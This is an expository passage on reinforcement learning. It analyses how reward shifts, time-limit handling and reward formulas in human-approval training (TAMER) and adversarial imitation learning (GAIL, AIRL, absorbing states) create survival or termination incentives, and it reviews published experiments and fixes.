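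### Does corrected centring help?

De Asis and colleagues first compared corrected centring with ordinary Q-learning in a 10×10 grid, with the start and exit in opposite corners. In the "painful" version every step gave −1, and in the "sparse" version the only reward was 1 at the exit. Averaged over 100 runs at γ = 0.9, centring led to clearly more completed episodes per step in the painful grid and made almost no difference in the sparse one. The best learning rate for b in the sparse grid was the smallest they tried, which nearly switched centring off. They suggest that values vary more between states in the painful grid, and that the main difficulty in the sparse grid may be finding the exit at all.

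The other tests used *streaming* learners, which learn from each step once and then discard it.

| Tasks | Clear gain from centring | Little or no clear difference |
|---|---|---|
| MinAtar (simplified Atari games) | Asterix, Freeway, Seaquest, SpaceInvaders | Breakout |
| MuJoCo (simulated bodies) | Ant, HalfCheetah | Hopper, Humanoid, Walker2d |
| Painful Reacher (an arm that loses 1 per step until it reaches a target) | Easy and hard versions | |

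Each result is an average over 30 runs. De Asis and colleagues built Painful Reacher to imitate the painful grid, so the gains there confirm their account of when centring helps but don't indicate how common such tasks are. They report the best of six learning rates for b in each case. A learning rate of zero reproduces the original algorithm, so the tuned version unsurprisingly never did worse.

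These experiments support centring more than they support the terminal correction, and the case for the correction rests on the algebra, which is solid. The experiments compare corrected centring with uncentred learners and with PopArt, another method that normalises value estimates. They don't include centring alone, so they don't show how much damage omitting the correction does in practice. HalfCheetah has a time limit but no terminal states, so its gain is a result about a continuing task.

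### Using a shift to steer exploration

A reward shift also changes how much each reward differs from an untrained agent's predictions, and some researchers add one for this reason. *Exploit Reward Shifting in Value-Based Deep-RL* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) uses the fact that adding b to every reward raises every value by b/(1 − γ) in a task that never ends. Because a neural network's estimates usually start near zero, shifting the rewards by b is equivalent to keeping the original rewards and starting the estimates at −b/(1 − γ).

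Setting b = −0.5 with γ = 0.99 is equivalent to a starting estimate of +50, which pushes the agent towards untried actions, as −1 per step did in Müller and Kudenko's account. A positive b makes untried actions look bad, so the agent stays close to those it has already tried.

Sun and colleagues put this to use in three ways:

- In *offline* learning, the agent has only a fixed set of recorded steps and can't test its guesses, so caution is valuable. Adding a positive shift to two existing offline algorithms improved their results, and a negative shift made them worse.
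- For simulated bodies, they trained three value networks on the same experience with shifts of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and picked one at random for each policy update. This beat TD3, the algorithm it was built on, in all five tasks.
- For exploration, they looked at random network distillation, the bonus for unfamiliar states. The bonus begins near its maximum everywhere, so for Q-learning with a neural network it acts at first like a positive shift. On MountainCar and four small grid worlds, adding it gave worse results than using no bonus. Subtracting 1 or 1.5 from the bonus, so that it was never positive, gave better ones.

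The argument assumes that episodes never end, which isn't true of several of these tasks. MountainCar and the grid worlds end when the agent reaches the goal, and Hopper ends when the body falls.

The mismatch can even help the method. Consider a grid world with a reward of 1 at the goal. If the estimates started at 50, an agent that reached the goal would find it worth 1 instead of 50, and would try all the alternatives before going back. With a shift of −0.5 and estimates starting at zero, the goal gives a reward of 0.5, which is higher than the estimates around it. Some of the faster learning in these grids may therefore come from having changed the task. The terminal correction would restore the equivalence by adding −50 on the last step instead of −0.5, but the goal would then again look worse than the untried alternatives.

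The change of task is harmless where reaching the goal is the only way to end the episode, but not in the maze with a pit. A positive reward shift in the offline Hopper data adds an incentive to survive, which may help for reasons that have little to do with caution. Sun and colleagues say they have no theory for choosing the size of the shift.

### When the clock runs out

Training code can mishandle the end of an episode even when no constant is added to the rewards. Many algorithms update the estimate for a state towards r + γV(s′), the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Using the next state's estimate in this way is called *bootstrapping*. If s′ is terminal, no reward follows, so the target is just r.

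If a time limit stops an episode in an ordinary state and the code treats that state as terminal, the code counts the state's future rewards as zero. This overestimates the state's value if those rewards would have been negative and underestimates it if they would have been positive.

A small calculation gives the size of the error. Suppose an agent with no clock sits in one state for −1 per step, γ is 0.99, and every episode stops after 100 steps. Sitting there for ever is worth −100. But one update in a hundred now has a future of zero, so the estimate settles where

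V = −1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × V,

which gives about −50. If the agent could leave at once by paying a penalty of 60, it should do so, yet staying looks cheaper. With +1 per step, the same mistake lowers the estimate from 100 to 50, and the agent would give up 100 for an exit worth 60. In this simple case, the mistake acts like a lower discount factor, and it weakens both the termination incentive from negative rewards and the survival incentive from positive ones.

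In larger tasks, the error is concentrated in the states where the agent tends to be when time runs out. The agent can influence which states these are, even though it can't change the time limit.

### Show the agent the clock, or look past it

The right way to handle a time limit depends on whether it is part of the task. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a method for each case. If the agent has only T steps, as in a timed game, *time-awareness* adds the remaining time to its observations. If the limit exists only to reset the simulator and give the agent more varied experience, *partial-episode bootstrapping* keeps bootstrapping from the last state, so the target at a time limit is r + γV(s′), as on any other step.

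One of their grids separates the two aims. The agent receives a reward of 50 for reaching one corner and 20 for reaching the opposite corner. It loses 1 for each move but nothing for staying still, and every episode ends after 3 steps.

- An agent with no clock and no special treatment of the limit always headed for the nearest goal, even when it was too far away to get there in time.
- A time-aware agent went for the nearest goal if it had time and otherwise stayed where it was.
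- An agent with partial-episode bootstrapping always headed for the 50, which is the best policy if there is no limit.

An agent can't solve some timed tasks without knowing how much time is left. In another example, the agent can wait for a reward of 0 or jump for +1, but after jumping it loses 1 on every remaining step. With ten steps, the best plan is to wait for nine and jump on the last. An agent that can't tell which step it is on does best by never jumping.

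Pardo and colleagues then trained PPO on Hopper with a limit of 300 steps. The time-aware agent learned to throw itself forward just before the end, when falling could no longer reduce its reward. Without discounting, the agent that had no information about time learned to stand still and collect the survival bonus, as Mania and colleagues' Humanoids did under a very different algorithm.

A robot that dives at step 300 is not useful if it is meant to keep moving. With partial-episode bootstrapping, an agent trained only on 200-step episodes hopped for at least a million steps, or about two hours. The same method clearly beat standard PPO on Walker2d and on a task without terminal states, where the agent pushes a cube to a series of targets. Training episodes in the cube task lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target, and the test lasted 1,000 steps.

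Their last experiment tests replay buffers in a grid with a reward of −1 per step and a limit of 200 steps, where earlier researchers had found that a larger buffer made Q-learning much slower. Pardo and colleagues reproduced this result, then changed only how the time limit was treated, and the size of the buffer hardly mattered. As the agent improves, it runs out of time less often and in different places, but with a large buffer it keeps learning from old steps on which running out of time ended the penalties.

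Bootstrapping is only as accurate as the value estimate for the last state. If the agent can't reach much of the task within the time limit, some of these estimates will be guesses, so Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting state.

The two repairs in this section must also be consistent. If the code centres rewards and bootstraps past the time limit, a truncated step should receive the ordinary −b, because the value of the next state already includes the rest of the correction. Giving it −b/(1 − γ) instead would count the rest of the correction twice. If b is negative, the agent would then get a large bonus for being in whatever state it occupied when time ran out. Müller and Kudenko's agent kept returning to an ordinary square where the limit had once stopped it because of a bonus of this kind.

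### What current software does

Gym, the standard library of training tasks, used to report the end of an episode with a single flag, "done". Information about time limits was available separately, but code could easily ignore it. Since version 0.26, each step returns two flags, "terminated" and "truncated". The Farama Foundation maintains Gym's successor, Gymnasium. The foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains that the change was made because a time limit lies outside the task itself. According to its *Handling Time Limits*, the correct target drops the future value only when "terminated" is true.

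The new interface makes the correct calculation possible but doesn't enforce it. One user reported on GitHub that the example code for a deep Q-learning agent combined the two flags into a single "done" and multiplied the future value by 1 − done, which repeats the old error.

When a program runs many copies of a task at once, a finished copy restarts automatically, so the next observation may be the first state of a new episode. Bootstrapping from it would use the wrong state's value, so Gymnasium supplies the old episode's final observation separately in this mode. Farama Foundation's *Deep Dive* on these parallel environments notes that programmers don't need this observation if they choose not to bootstrap at a time limit, "accepting the value error". That error matters more when episodes often run out of time and when the remaining rewards are large. In Walker2d and Humanoid, Pardo and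 colleagues found that it mattered more as training went on, because better agents stay upright long enough to reach the limit.

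## Agents trained by human approval

In the tasks so far, a program calculated the reward. A person can supply it instead, by watching the agent and pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval. This lets people who can't program teach an agent what they want. But if the agent treats the key presses as ordinary rewards, it will look for behaviour that collects as much approval as possible. If the task ends when the agent reaches a goal, this can mean staying away from the goal.

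*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) reports six experiments on this problem. The agents use a method called TAMER to predict how much the trainer will approve of each action in each state, and use these predictions as rewards. An approving key press counts as +1 and a disapproving one as −1, and several quick presses send a stronger signal. Because people need time to react, TAMER credits each press to what the agent was doing a fraction of a second earlier.

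### Loops that earn more praise than blame

People who train agents this way tend to reward more than they punish. In an earlier experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal, 16 of 18 trainers gave more positive than negative signals during the first quarter of training, when agents usually perform worst. Knox and Stone found that 45 of the 46 trainers in their own earlier work on Tetris and Mountain Car gave more positive than negative reward, and the other gave equal amounts. The 45 included eight Tetris trainers whose agents cleared fewer than ten lines per game.

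A *positive circuit* is a sequence of actions that returns the agent to where it started and earns more approval than disapproval. As with the circling bicycle, an undiscounted agent gains more by repeating the circuit forever than by reaching the goal, however large the goal's reward.

With discounting, the outcome depends on γ. Suppose a trainer gives +1 for each step towards the goal, −0.5 for each step away and +5 for entering the goal. An agent standing next to the goal can enter it and receive 5, or it can step away and come back, over and over. Each round trip gives −0.5 and then γ, and the next one starts two steps later, so looping for ever is worth

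(−0.5 + γ)/(1 − γ²).

The return from looping is about 2.1 at γ = 0.9 and 24.6 at γ = 0.99. Looping becomes better than finishing at a γ of about 0.954. To make finishing attractive at γ = 0.99, the trainer would have to reward the goal with the equivalent of 25 key presses.

The whole problem in this example comes from a reward shift. Signals of +1 and −0.5 are balanced signals of +0.75 and −0.75 with 0.25 added to each. With the balanced signals, a round trip would give −0.75 + 0.75γ, which is negative for any γ below 1, so the agent would always go in.

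### Training at different discount factors

Knox and Stone used records of 19 people who had trained agents on Mountain Car. Those agents had used γ = 0, so they chose whichever action had the highest predicted immediate approval. For each trainer, Knox and Stone used the predicted approval as a fixed reward function and trained new agents on it at 15 discount factors. At γ = 0.99, the final policies for 18 of the 19 trainers never reached the goal within the 400-step limit, and at γ = 1 no trainer's final policy reached it. Yet for every trainer, the agent collected more predicted approval per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents trained at γ = 1, and all five moved in loops.

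These trainers had been teaching short-sighted agents and might have given far-sighted ones different feedback. In the next experiment, each trainer worked with an agent that used the discount factor being tested. The trainers had to teach a simulated robot frog to find water in a grid of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 moves. Knox and Stone recruited ten people for each of five discount factors through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They excluded some for technical errors or too little feedback, which left 42. Training stopped after the frog had reached the water five times or after 300 steps.

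The agent, VI-TAMER, knew the layout of the grid and recalculated the value of every square about 40 times per step. It therefore nearly always followed the best policy for its current predictions, so bad planning can't explain its failures. Working back from the group sizes and the reported significance tests, the frog reached the water all five times for

- 10 of 10 trainers at γ = 0;
- 7 of 8 at γ = 0.7;
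- 5 of 10 at γ = 0.9;
- 1 of 7 at γ = 1.

The groups are small, and the difference between 0 and 0.7 could easily be due to chance, but the difference between 0 and 1 is very unlikely to be (p = 0.0006).

Two thirds of the trainers gave more positive than negative reward overall. All ten did at γ = 0, but most gave more negative reward at γ = 0.99 and γ = 1. Some trainers apparently adapted to the agent. One in the γ = 0.9 group reported that the frog hardly responded to reward and that only punishment worked. Within each group, every agent that never reached the water received a higher ratio of positive to negative reward than any agent that did reach it. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, because one would expect trainers to punish a failing agent more, which would produce the opposite pattern.

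Knox and Stone also searched the learned reward functions for positive circuits and found at least one in 35 of 42. Even among the trainers who gave mostly negative reward, half created one. An earlier paper, *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), reports that 66.7 per cent of trainers created positive circuits, but that figure is the share who gave mostly positive reward.

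### What short-sightedness costs

An agent with γ = 0 ignores future approval, so it won't go round in a loop to collect more of it. It compares only the approval it expects for each action now, so adding the same amount to every action doesn't change its choice. It moves towards the goal as long as the trainer prefers a step towards the goal to a step away. Most earlier projects used low discount factors, such as 0.7 or 0.75, without explaining why. One used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for about 13% of its full value.

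The drawback of setting γ = 0 is that the trainer has to teach every move. A large reward at the goal has no effect on what the agent does ten squares away, so the trainer can't just reward the destination and leave the agent to find a route. The agent can't discover a better route than the trainer's, and it has no incentive to look for a detour if something blocks the way.

Keeping a high γ and making all human reward negative would always give the agent an incentive to end the episode. Knox and Stone reject this approach because it assumes that every ending is good. A trainer might want the agent to avoid some endings, such as a crash, and the incentive could make those attractive too.

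### Sending the agent back to the start

Their solution is to make the task *continuing*, so that the agent can still earn approval after reaching the goal. When it enters the goal, it returns to the start, and the rewards it earns from then on count towards the value of having reached the goal.

In the earlier example, suppose the start is five steps from the goal. Each lap earns a total of 4 over the first four steps and 5 on the last, an average of 1.8 per step, while the loop beside the goal averages 0.25. When γ is close to 1, the option with the higher average reward per step is better, so the agent keeps going to the goal. Extra praise on every step raises both averages equally, so it doesn't change the choice, as in any task that never ends.

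Knox and Stone repeated the frog experiment with this change and 107 trainers. At γ = 0.99, 19 of 23 trainers got the frog to the water all five times, compared with 14 of 20 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 1, which is usually unsuitable for a task that never ends, 12 of 23 did. Success rates did not differ significantly among the discount factors below 1. Praise was also no longer associated with failure. For γ up to 0.9, the more successful agents had received relatively more positive reward, as one would expect if trainers praise good work.

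The two frog experiments took place at different times with different people, so comparing them isn't a randomised test of the continuing version. In a later experiment, Knox and Stone added a pit closer to the start than the water and randomly assigned trainers to an episodic or a continuing version, both at γ = 0.99. The two groups had 15 and 16 trainers. VI-TAMER's success rate was much higher in the continuing version (p < 0.0001 for reaching the water ten times).

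### Did the far-sighted agents learn the goal?

If low discount factors work in both versions, a high one needs another justification. Knox and Stone argue that an agent with a high discount factor can learn the trainer's goal as well as which moves the trainer likes. They tested this on the agents that had learned to reach the water in the continuing version.

Knox and Stone first tested every agent from ten starting squares that were off the best route. At γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 agents reached the water from all ten, and agents trained at lower discount factors did so less often. They point out that the far-sighted agents may have visited more of these squares during training, so the result doesn't show whether those agents did better because they had learned where the goal was or because they had more experience of the squares.

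In the second test, Knox and Stone blocked the best route two squares before the water. Nine of the 19 agents trained at γ = 0.99 found another way, compared with 1 of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values. This is stronger evidence, since an agent that had only memorised approved moves would get stuck at the block. But more than half of the agents trained at γ = 0.99 failed, and those that succeeded had a planner with an accurate model of every move. Knox and Stone say such an agent might outperform its trainer, but none of their experiments tests this.

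### Agents that can't plan everything

The grid has only 30 squares. In a large task, an agent can't keep recalculating the value of every state, and most algorithms update mainly the states near the ones they visit. Knox and Stone built a version of their agent that plans this way and tested it on the continuing frog task at γ = 0.99. The median number of steps before the frog first found the water rose from 70 to 250. The success rate fell sharply (p = 0.0001) and was about the same in the episodic and continuing versions.

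Their explanation is that generous approval discourages exploration, as a positive reward shift did in Sun and colleagues' experiments. The agent stays among the nearby squares, so the trainer never has a chance to reward it near the water. Knox and Stone suggest starting the agent's predictions at roughly the average reward instead of zero, but they didn't try it. Subtracting the average, as in reward centring, might help similarly.

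In Mountain Car, changing the task from episodic to continuing with the same 19 reward functions improved performance at every γ from 0.3 upwards, by as much as 153 steps per episode at γ = 0.99. But performance was still best at γ = 0.7 and poor above 0.9. In the episodic version of the task with the pit, the weaker planner succeeded more often than VI-TAMER (p = 0.04), probably because it was worse at finding the positive circuits.

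The case for far-sighted learning from approval therefore depends on experiments in one small grid, with an agent that can plan over the whole grid. Knox and Stone recommend short-sighted learning for current applications and treat far-sighted learning as a topic for research.

### Approval as information

Ho, Littman and colleagues later investigated why people create positive circuits in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015). They asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without entering the garden. The possible responses ranged from an uncomfortable shock (−1) to treats (+1). Thirty-six of the trainers gave a net positive reward for a six-step loop along the path and back through the garden. In a second experiment, 37 people each trained one dog that appeared to improve over eight days. On the last day the dog walked the loop, and 24 trainers still gave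 it a positive total. The average total fell from 1.20 to 0.67, partly because some trainers gave smaller rewards once the dog had learned the task.

This supports the claim that people create positive circuits, using a different task and a much finer feedback scale than two keys. The trainers didn't assume that dogs ignore the future, since 92 per cent in the first experiment thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to no feedback at all. Ho and colleagues conclude that people use praise to tell the learner that an action was correct, and don't expect the learner to treat praise as something to accumulate. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) added experiments in which people taught learning algorithms that responded to their feedback, and found the same strong tendency to create positive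 circuits.

The dog experiment also shows a limit of the continuing version. A group of 17 trainers praised the dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house. If every step on the path earns +1, pacing back and forth earns as much per step as walking to the house, and sending the dog back to the start does not change that. Only an extra reward at the door, or less praise for walking the wrong way, would give a far-sighted learner a reason to go in.

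If approval is a comment on an action, an algorithm shouldn't add it up. Some later methods ask people to compare whole stretches of behaviour instead. Another, COACH, introduced in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), keeps the approval signals but treats each one as an estimate of the action's *advantage*, meaning how much better the action is than what the agent usually does in that state. If approval works this way, a trainer stops praising behaviour once it has become normal, much as some of the dog trainers did.

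COACH makes an action more likely after approval and less likely after disapproval. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) applies the method to neural networks, using a signal of −1, 0 or 1 that sets only the direction of the change. Adding a constant to every signal has no effect on average, because the probabilities of the actions in a state must add up to 1 and so can't all rise together.

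That protection is weaker if the algorithm also credits each signal to earlier actions. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) analyses a version of COACH that does this. If the feedback is an advantage, later signals average zero whatever the agent did before, so they don't favour any earlier action. But if the trainer gives more praise than blame even for ordinary behaviour, an action that prolongs the episode gets credit for more of that praise, which restores the survival incentive.

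## Imitation learning with rewards of one sign

People can demonstrate a task to an agent instead of judging its every action, which can be tedious. The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is *behavioural cloning*, which trains a network to predict the expert's action in each state. Its errors add up over an episode because each one takes the agent further from the states that the expert visited. *Adversarial imitation learning* tries to correct this by letting the agent practise and rewarding it for steps that resemble the expert's. This method doesn't need a hand-written reward function for the task, but someone still has to choose the formula that turns resemblance into a reward. Two of the three formulas below give rewards of the same sign on every step, so the agent has a reason to prolong the episode if the rewards are positive, or end it if they are negative, whatever the expert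 did.

### Turning a classifier into a reward

Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced the best-known version, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in 2016. The training program repeats three steps:

- it runs the agent's current policy in the task and stores what the agent did;
- it trains a classifier, the *discriminator*, to tell the agent's steps from the expert's;
- it improves the policy by reinforcement learning, with a reward calculated from the discriminator's output.

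Let D be the probability the discriminator assigns to a step having come from the expert. If the discriminator is perfectly trained on equal numbers of expert and agent steps, D = e/(e + p), where e is the step's share of the expert's steps and p is its share of the agent's. A step that only the agent takes has D = 0. If the agent copies the expert exactly, D is 1/2 for every step they take.

GAIL's usual reward is −log(1 − D). Some researchers use log D instead, and a related method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), uses log D − log(1 − D). With natural logarithms, the rewards are:

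| D | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

All three formulas give higher rewards to more expert-like steps, but they equal zero at different values of D. Near D = 1/2, they are nearly positive affine transformations of one another. Halving the AIRL reward and adding 0.69 gives roughly −log(1 − D), and halving it and subtracting 0.69 gives roughly log D. An agent that already imitates well therefore gets almost the same rewards under each formula, apart from scale and a reward shift.

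The theory behind these formulas mostly leaves out the shift. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk et al., 2021) notes that each reward leads the agent to minimise a particular measure of the difference between its behaviour and the expert's, assuming all episodes have the same length. When lengths vary, −log(1 − D) creates a survival incentive because it is never negative, and log D creates a termination incentive because it is never positive. The AIRL reward can have either sign, but early in training the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent from the expert, so D is small and most of the agent's rewards are negative.

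Papers define D differently, so anyone copying a formula should check which definition it uses. In the original GAIL paper, D is the probability that a step is the agent's, so D and 1 − D swap places in the formulas. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) uses that convention for the discriminator's training objective and the opposite one for the rewards. Implementing both as printed would reward the agent for being easy to tell apart from the expert.

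### Why looping earns more than finishing

Kostrikov and colleagues show the survival incentive in a task with two ordinary states and a goal. From state 1 the agent can only move to state 2. From state 2 it can enter the goal, which ends the episode, or go back to state 1. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Suppose the agent instead goes back once, so its route is 1, 2, 1, 2, goal.

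Call the reward for moving from 1 to 2 x, and the reward for entering the goal y. The expert never steps back, so a well-trained discriminator has D near 0 for that step, and −log(1 − D) is also near 0. The two returns are

- expert's route: x + γy;
- route with one loop: x + 0 + γ²x + γ³y.

The expert's route has the higher return only if γy > γ²x + γ³y, which rearranges to

x < y·(1 − γ²)/γ.

When γ = 0.99, the factor on the right is 0.0199/0.99, or about 0.02, so the reward for entering the goal would have to be about 50 times the reward for the step before it.

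The discriminator produces a very different ratio. Half of the expert's steps and half of the looping agent's go from 1 to 2, which gives D = 1/2. Entering the goal makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the agent's, which gives D = 2/3. In natural logarithms, x is then 0.693 and y is 1.099. Kostrikov and colleagues print the base-10 values, 0.3 and 0.477. Changing the base scales both rewards equally, so it doesn't affect the conclusion. With natural logarithms, the looping route returns 2.44 and the expert's 1.78. The expert's route would be better only for γ below about 0.73.

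As the agent loops more, the discriminator corrects this far too slowly. Entering the goal becomes rarer among the agent's steps, so D for that step rises. If the agent loops k times before finishing, D for the last step is (k + 1)/(k + 2) and the reward is log(k + 2), while x stays at 0.693. At γ = 0.99, finishing is better only if the last reward exceeds 34.5, which takes about 10¹⁵ loops.

The problem also occurs in other tasks. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Rohit Jena, Siddharth Agrawal and Katia Sycara consider an ideal discriminator that gives the same positive reward for every expert action and zero for every other action. When γ is above about 0.62, an agent next to the goal does better by stepping away and back forever than by entering the goal.

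If the reward is log D, it is negative at every step, so the agent would go straight to the goal in this task. But it might learn to fall in a task where falling also ends the episode.

### Imitation without an expert

Kostrikov and colleagues tested how well an agent could perform with only the sign of the reward to guide it. They fixed the discriminator's output, D, at 0.5 and trained an agent on Hopper with the reward −log(1 − D). The agent therefore received a constant 0.69 per step and no information from the expert. It still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score, and did better than behavioural cloning. A robot that only stayed upright would score about that much from Hopper's survival bonus.

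With the same formula, −log(1 − D), and no special treatment of the episode's end, an agent failed completely on two simulated robot-arm tasks, reaching a given block as fast as possible and pushing one block next to another. It was given 600 demonstrations, which people performed in virtual reality. A lack of data is an unlikely explanation, because GAIL can learn most of the standard simulated-body tasks from four demonstrations. The survival incentive matches the expert's behavior on those tasks but conflicts with it on the arm tasks.

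A high score on Hopper is therefore weak evidence of imitation, because part of it comes from the demonstrations and part from a reward formula that happens to suit the task. Running the same algorithm with D fixed at 0.5 gives a suitable baseline for separating the two. An agent that scores 3,000 has learned much less from the expert if the baseline is 1,000 than if it is near zero.

In a much larger study, Orsini and colleagues trained over 500,000 agents on ten combinations of task and demonstrator, with randomly chosen settings for dozens of design choices, and compared the 95th percentile of performance under each choice. In five of the ten combinations, longer episodes tend to mean better behaviour, because an episode ends early if the robot falls or drops a pen. On these tasks, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other reward formulas when the program left out absorbing states, but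 it lost that advantage when the program included them. They conclude that without absorbing states, the bias in the reward drives much of the learning.

*DERAIL* includes a pair of stay-or-leave tasks, EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−, that can detect this bias. It tests three public implementations of GAIL on both, with 15 random seeds each and demonstrations from an optimal expert. Two implementations matched the expert when staying was right and did worse than random when leaving was right, and the third did the reverse.

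All three implementations are called GAIL, so readers of a paper that reports only that name can't tell which incentive its agents had. Testing on only one of the two EarlyTerm tasks would also have been misleading, because each implementation looks perfect on the task that suits its bias. An algorithm can pass both tests only if it uses the demonstrations.

### Learning what the end is worth

The repair in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* treats the end of an episode as behaviour to imitate. When an episode reaches a terminal state, the program records a step into an absorbing state and another step from the absorbing state to itself. It marks the absorbing state with an extra number in the state description, which is 1 there and 0 everywhere else. It does this for the expert's episodes and the agent's, so the discriminator learns to judge these steps like any others, and its output gives the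 absorbing state a reward rₐ. The return from the last ordinary step is then

r(s_T, a_T) + γrₐ + γ²rₐ + … = r(s_T, a_T) + γrₐ/(1 − γ).

In the three-state example, suppose the discriminator can't distinguish the expert's absorbing steps from the agent's, so D = 1/2 and rₐ = 0.693. At γ = 0.99, the rewards after termination are worth about 68.6, on top of the reward for entering the goal. Looping forever from state 2 is worth only 34.5, so the agent should finish. The constant 0.69 built into −log(1 − D) no longer favours long episodes because the agent also receives it after the episode ends.

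The repair works in the other direction for a walking robot trained with log D. An expert that never falls has no absorbing steps, so these steps appear only in the agent's data and the discriminator gives them a low D. At D = 0.1, a fallen robot receives −2.30 per step forever, or about −228. A robot that stays up and imitates well receives −0.69 per step, or about −69, so the agent should stay up.

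With this change, Kostrikov and colleagues' agent quickly learned both robot-arm tasks from the human demonstrations. They also tried putting the closed form γrₐ/(1 − γ) directly into the training target, which should give the same answer without needing repeated updates to build up the absorbing state's value, but this was much less stable in practice. They don't explain why, but it is probably because rₐ changes each time the discriminator is updated, and the closed form multiplies every change by 99 at γ = 0.99. With the AIRL reward, a rise in D from 0.5 to 0.6 for the absorbing state would immediately add 40 to the target for every step that ends an episode. Repeated updates introduce such changes more gradually.

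*LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) uses the closed form, which it can do because its rewards are fixed. It starts from IQ-Learn, which has no separate discriminator. IQ-Learn learns the value Q(s, a) of each action and computes the implied reward as Q(s, a) − γV(s′), where V(s′) is the value of the next state. *LS-IQ* shows that IQ-Learn, as run in practice, pushes this implied reward towards one constant on the expert's steps and another on the agent's. With typical settings the constants are +1 and −1.

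An absorbing state is then worth 1/(1 − γ) in the expert's data and −1/(1 − γ) in the agent's, or +100 and −100 at γ = 0.99. IQ-Learn had counted both as zero, so when the agent ended an episode, IQ-Learn trained the value of the agent's last action towards −1. The consistent target is −1 − 0.99 × 100 = −100, so this greatly overvalued ending the episode.

Al-Hafez and colleagues tested the correction in a small task where a point must reach the middle of a map and entering a red area ends the episode. The expert never enters the red area. The agent reached the middle consistently with the corrected rule but not with IQ-Learn's original rule. One variant of IQ-Learn also did badly on three walking and hopping robots whose episodes often end in a fall, and Al-Hafez and colleagues suspect the same cause. LS-IQ did better on these robots, but it also replaces the learned targets on expert steps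 with fixed ones. That change improved its results significantly, so the robot scores don't show how much the absorbing-state correction contributed.

### Are rewards of both signs enough?

Jena and colleagues argue that the absorbing-state repair is unnecessary. They call a reward "neutral" if it can be positive or negative, like log D − log(1 − D), and claim that neutral rewards remove both incentives. Their argument again uses an ideal discriminator, which now gives R for an expert action and −R for any other. An agent next to the goal gets R for finishing. If it steps away and back forever, it gets

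−R + γR − γ²R + … = −R/(1 + γ),

which is negative, so finishing is better. An agent that follows the expert until the last step and then ends the episode the wrong way gets −R on that step instead of R, so it also does worse than the expert.

Jena and colleagues objected that the repair requires access to the task's program, which may not be available for a real robot or a closed simulator. They also suspected that it would slow learning, because the discriminator has to learn about one more state. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) similarly notes that the repair needs extra code around the simulator, and that it turns a finite task into an endless one.

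Their most interesting objection concerns tasks with good and bad endings. In GoToDoor, a grid world with four coloured doors, opening any door ends the episode and leads to the same absorbing state, but only the red door counts as success. If the absorbing state is worth 68.6, as in the example above, the agent receives that amount for any door, and a wrong door differs from the red one only by a lower reward on one step. The red door still has the highest return, but a small error in the value estimates can hide the difference.

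To test this, they trained agents on five grid worlds with 1,000 demonstrations each. Empty and DoorKey end only at the goal, apart from the time limit, while the other three can also end in failure. The average success rates were:

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| log D | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
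| log D with D fixed at 0.5 | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned absorbing-state reward | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

The complete failure of the reward −log(1 − D) is convincing, and its episodes always ran to the time limit. The row with D fixed at 0.5 corresponds to the Hopper experiment, since a constant penalty with no expert data was enough to solve Empty every time. The repair scored 26 per cent on GoToDoor, which is about what an agent would get by ignoring the colours, as expected if the objection is right.

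The advantage of the neutral reward over plain log D is less certain, because each figure comes from 60 test episodes (20 for each of three random seeds) and the gap on GoToDoor is about two episodes. The comparison with the repair also depends on Jena and colleagues' own version, which used a different learning algorithm from the original.

None of the five tasks requires the agent to survive, so the experiments can't show whether neutral rewards remove the termination incentive where survival matters. Kostrikov and colleagues had already tested the AIRL reward on tasks where it does, with and without a learned reward for the absorbing state. They report that without the learned reward, agents tend to end episodes early to escape negative rewards, and training can become unstable. They conclude that the AIRL reward also needs a learned absorbing-state reward. Orsini and colleagues also found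 that, on tasks where longer episodes are better, the AIRL reward did much worse than −log(1 − D) until the program handled absorbing states.

The argument from the ideal discriminator does not account for this because it starts with an agent that has already followed the expert to within one step of the goal. An untrained agent might choose the expert's action only 30 per cent of the time. It would then average 0.3R − 0.7R = −0.4R per step, for a discounted return of −40R if it continued forever at γ = 0.99. Falling over immediately would give a return of only −R. The optimal policy is still to imitate the expert, but the agent may first learn to fall, like the legged robots with heavy penalties.

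A reward that takes both signs can still be biased. If we add 0.5 to the AIRL reward, it still takes both signs, but an agent that imitates perfectly now receives 0.5 per step and has a reason to prolong the episode. The original AIRL reward is zero at D = 1/2, the discriminator's output under perfect imitation, and the unrepaired program gives zero after the episode ends, so ending the episode is worth as much as continuing with perfect imitation. This is a reasonable default when the agent is nearly competent, but it overvalues ending when the agent isn't.

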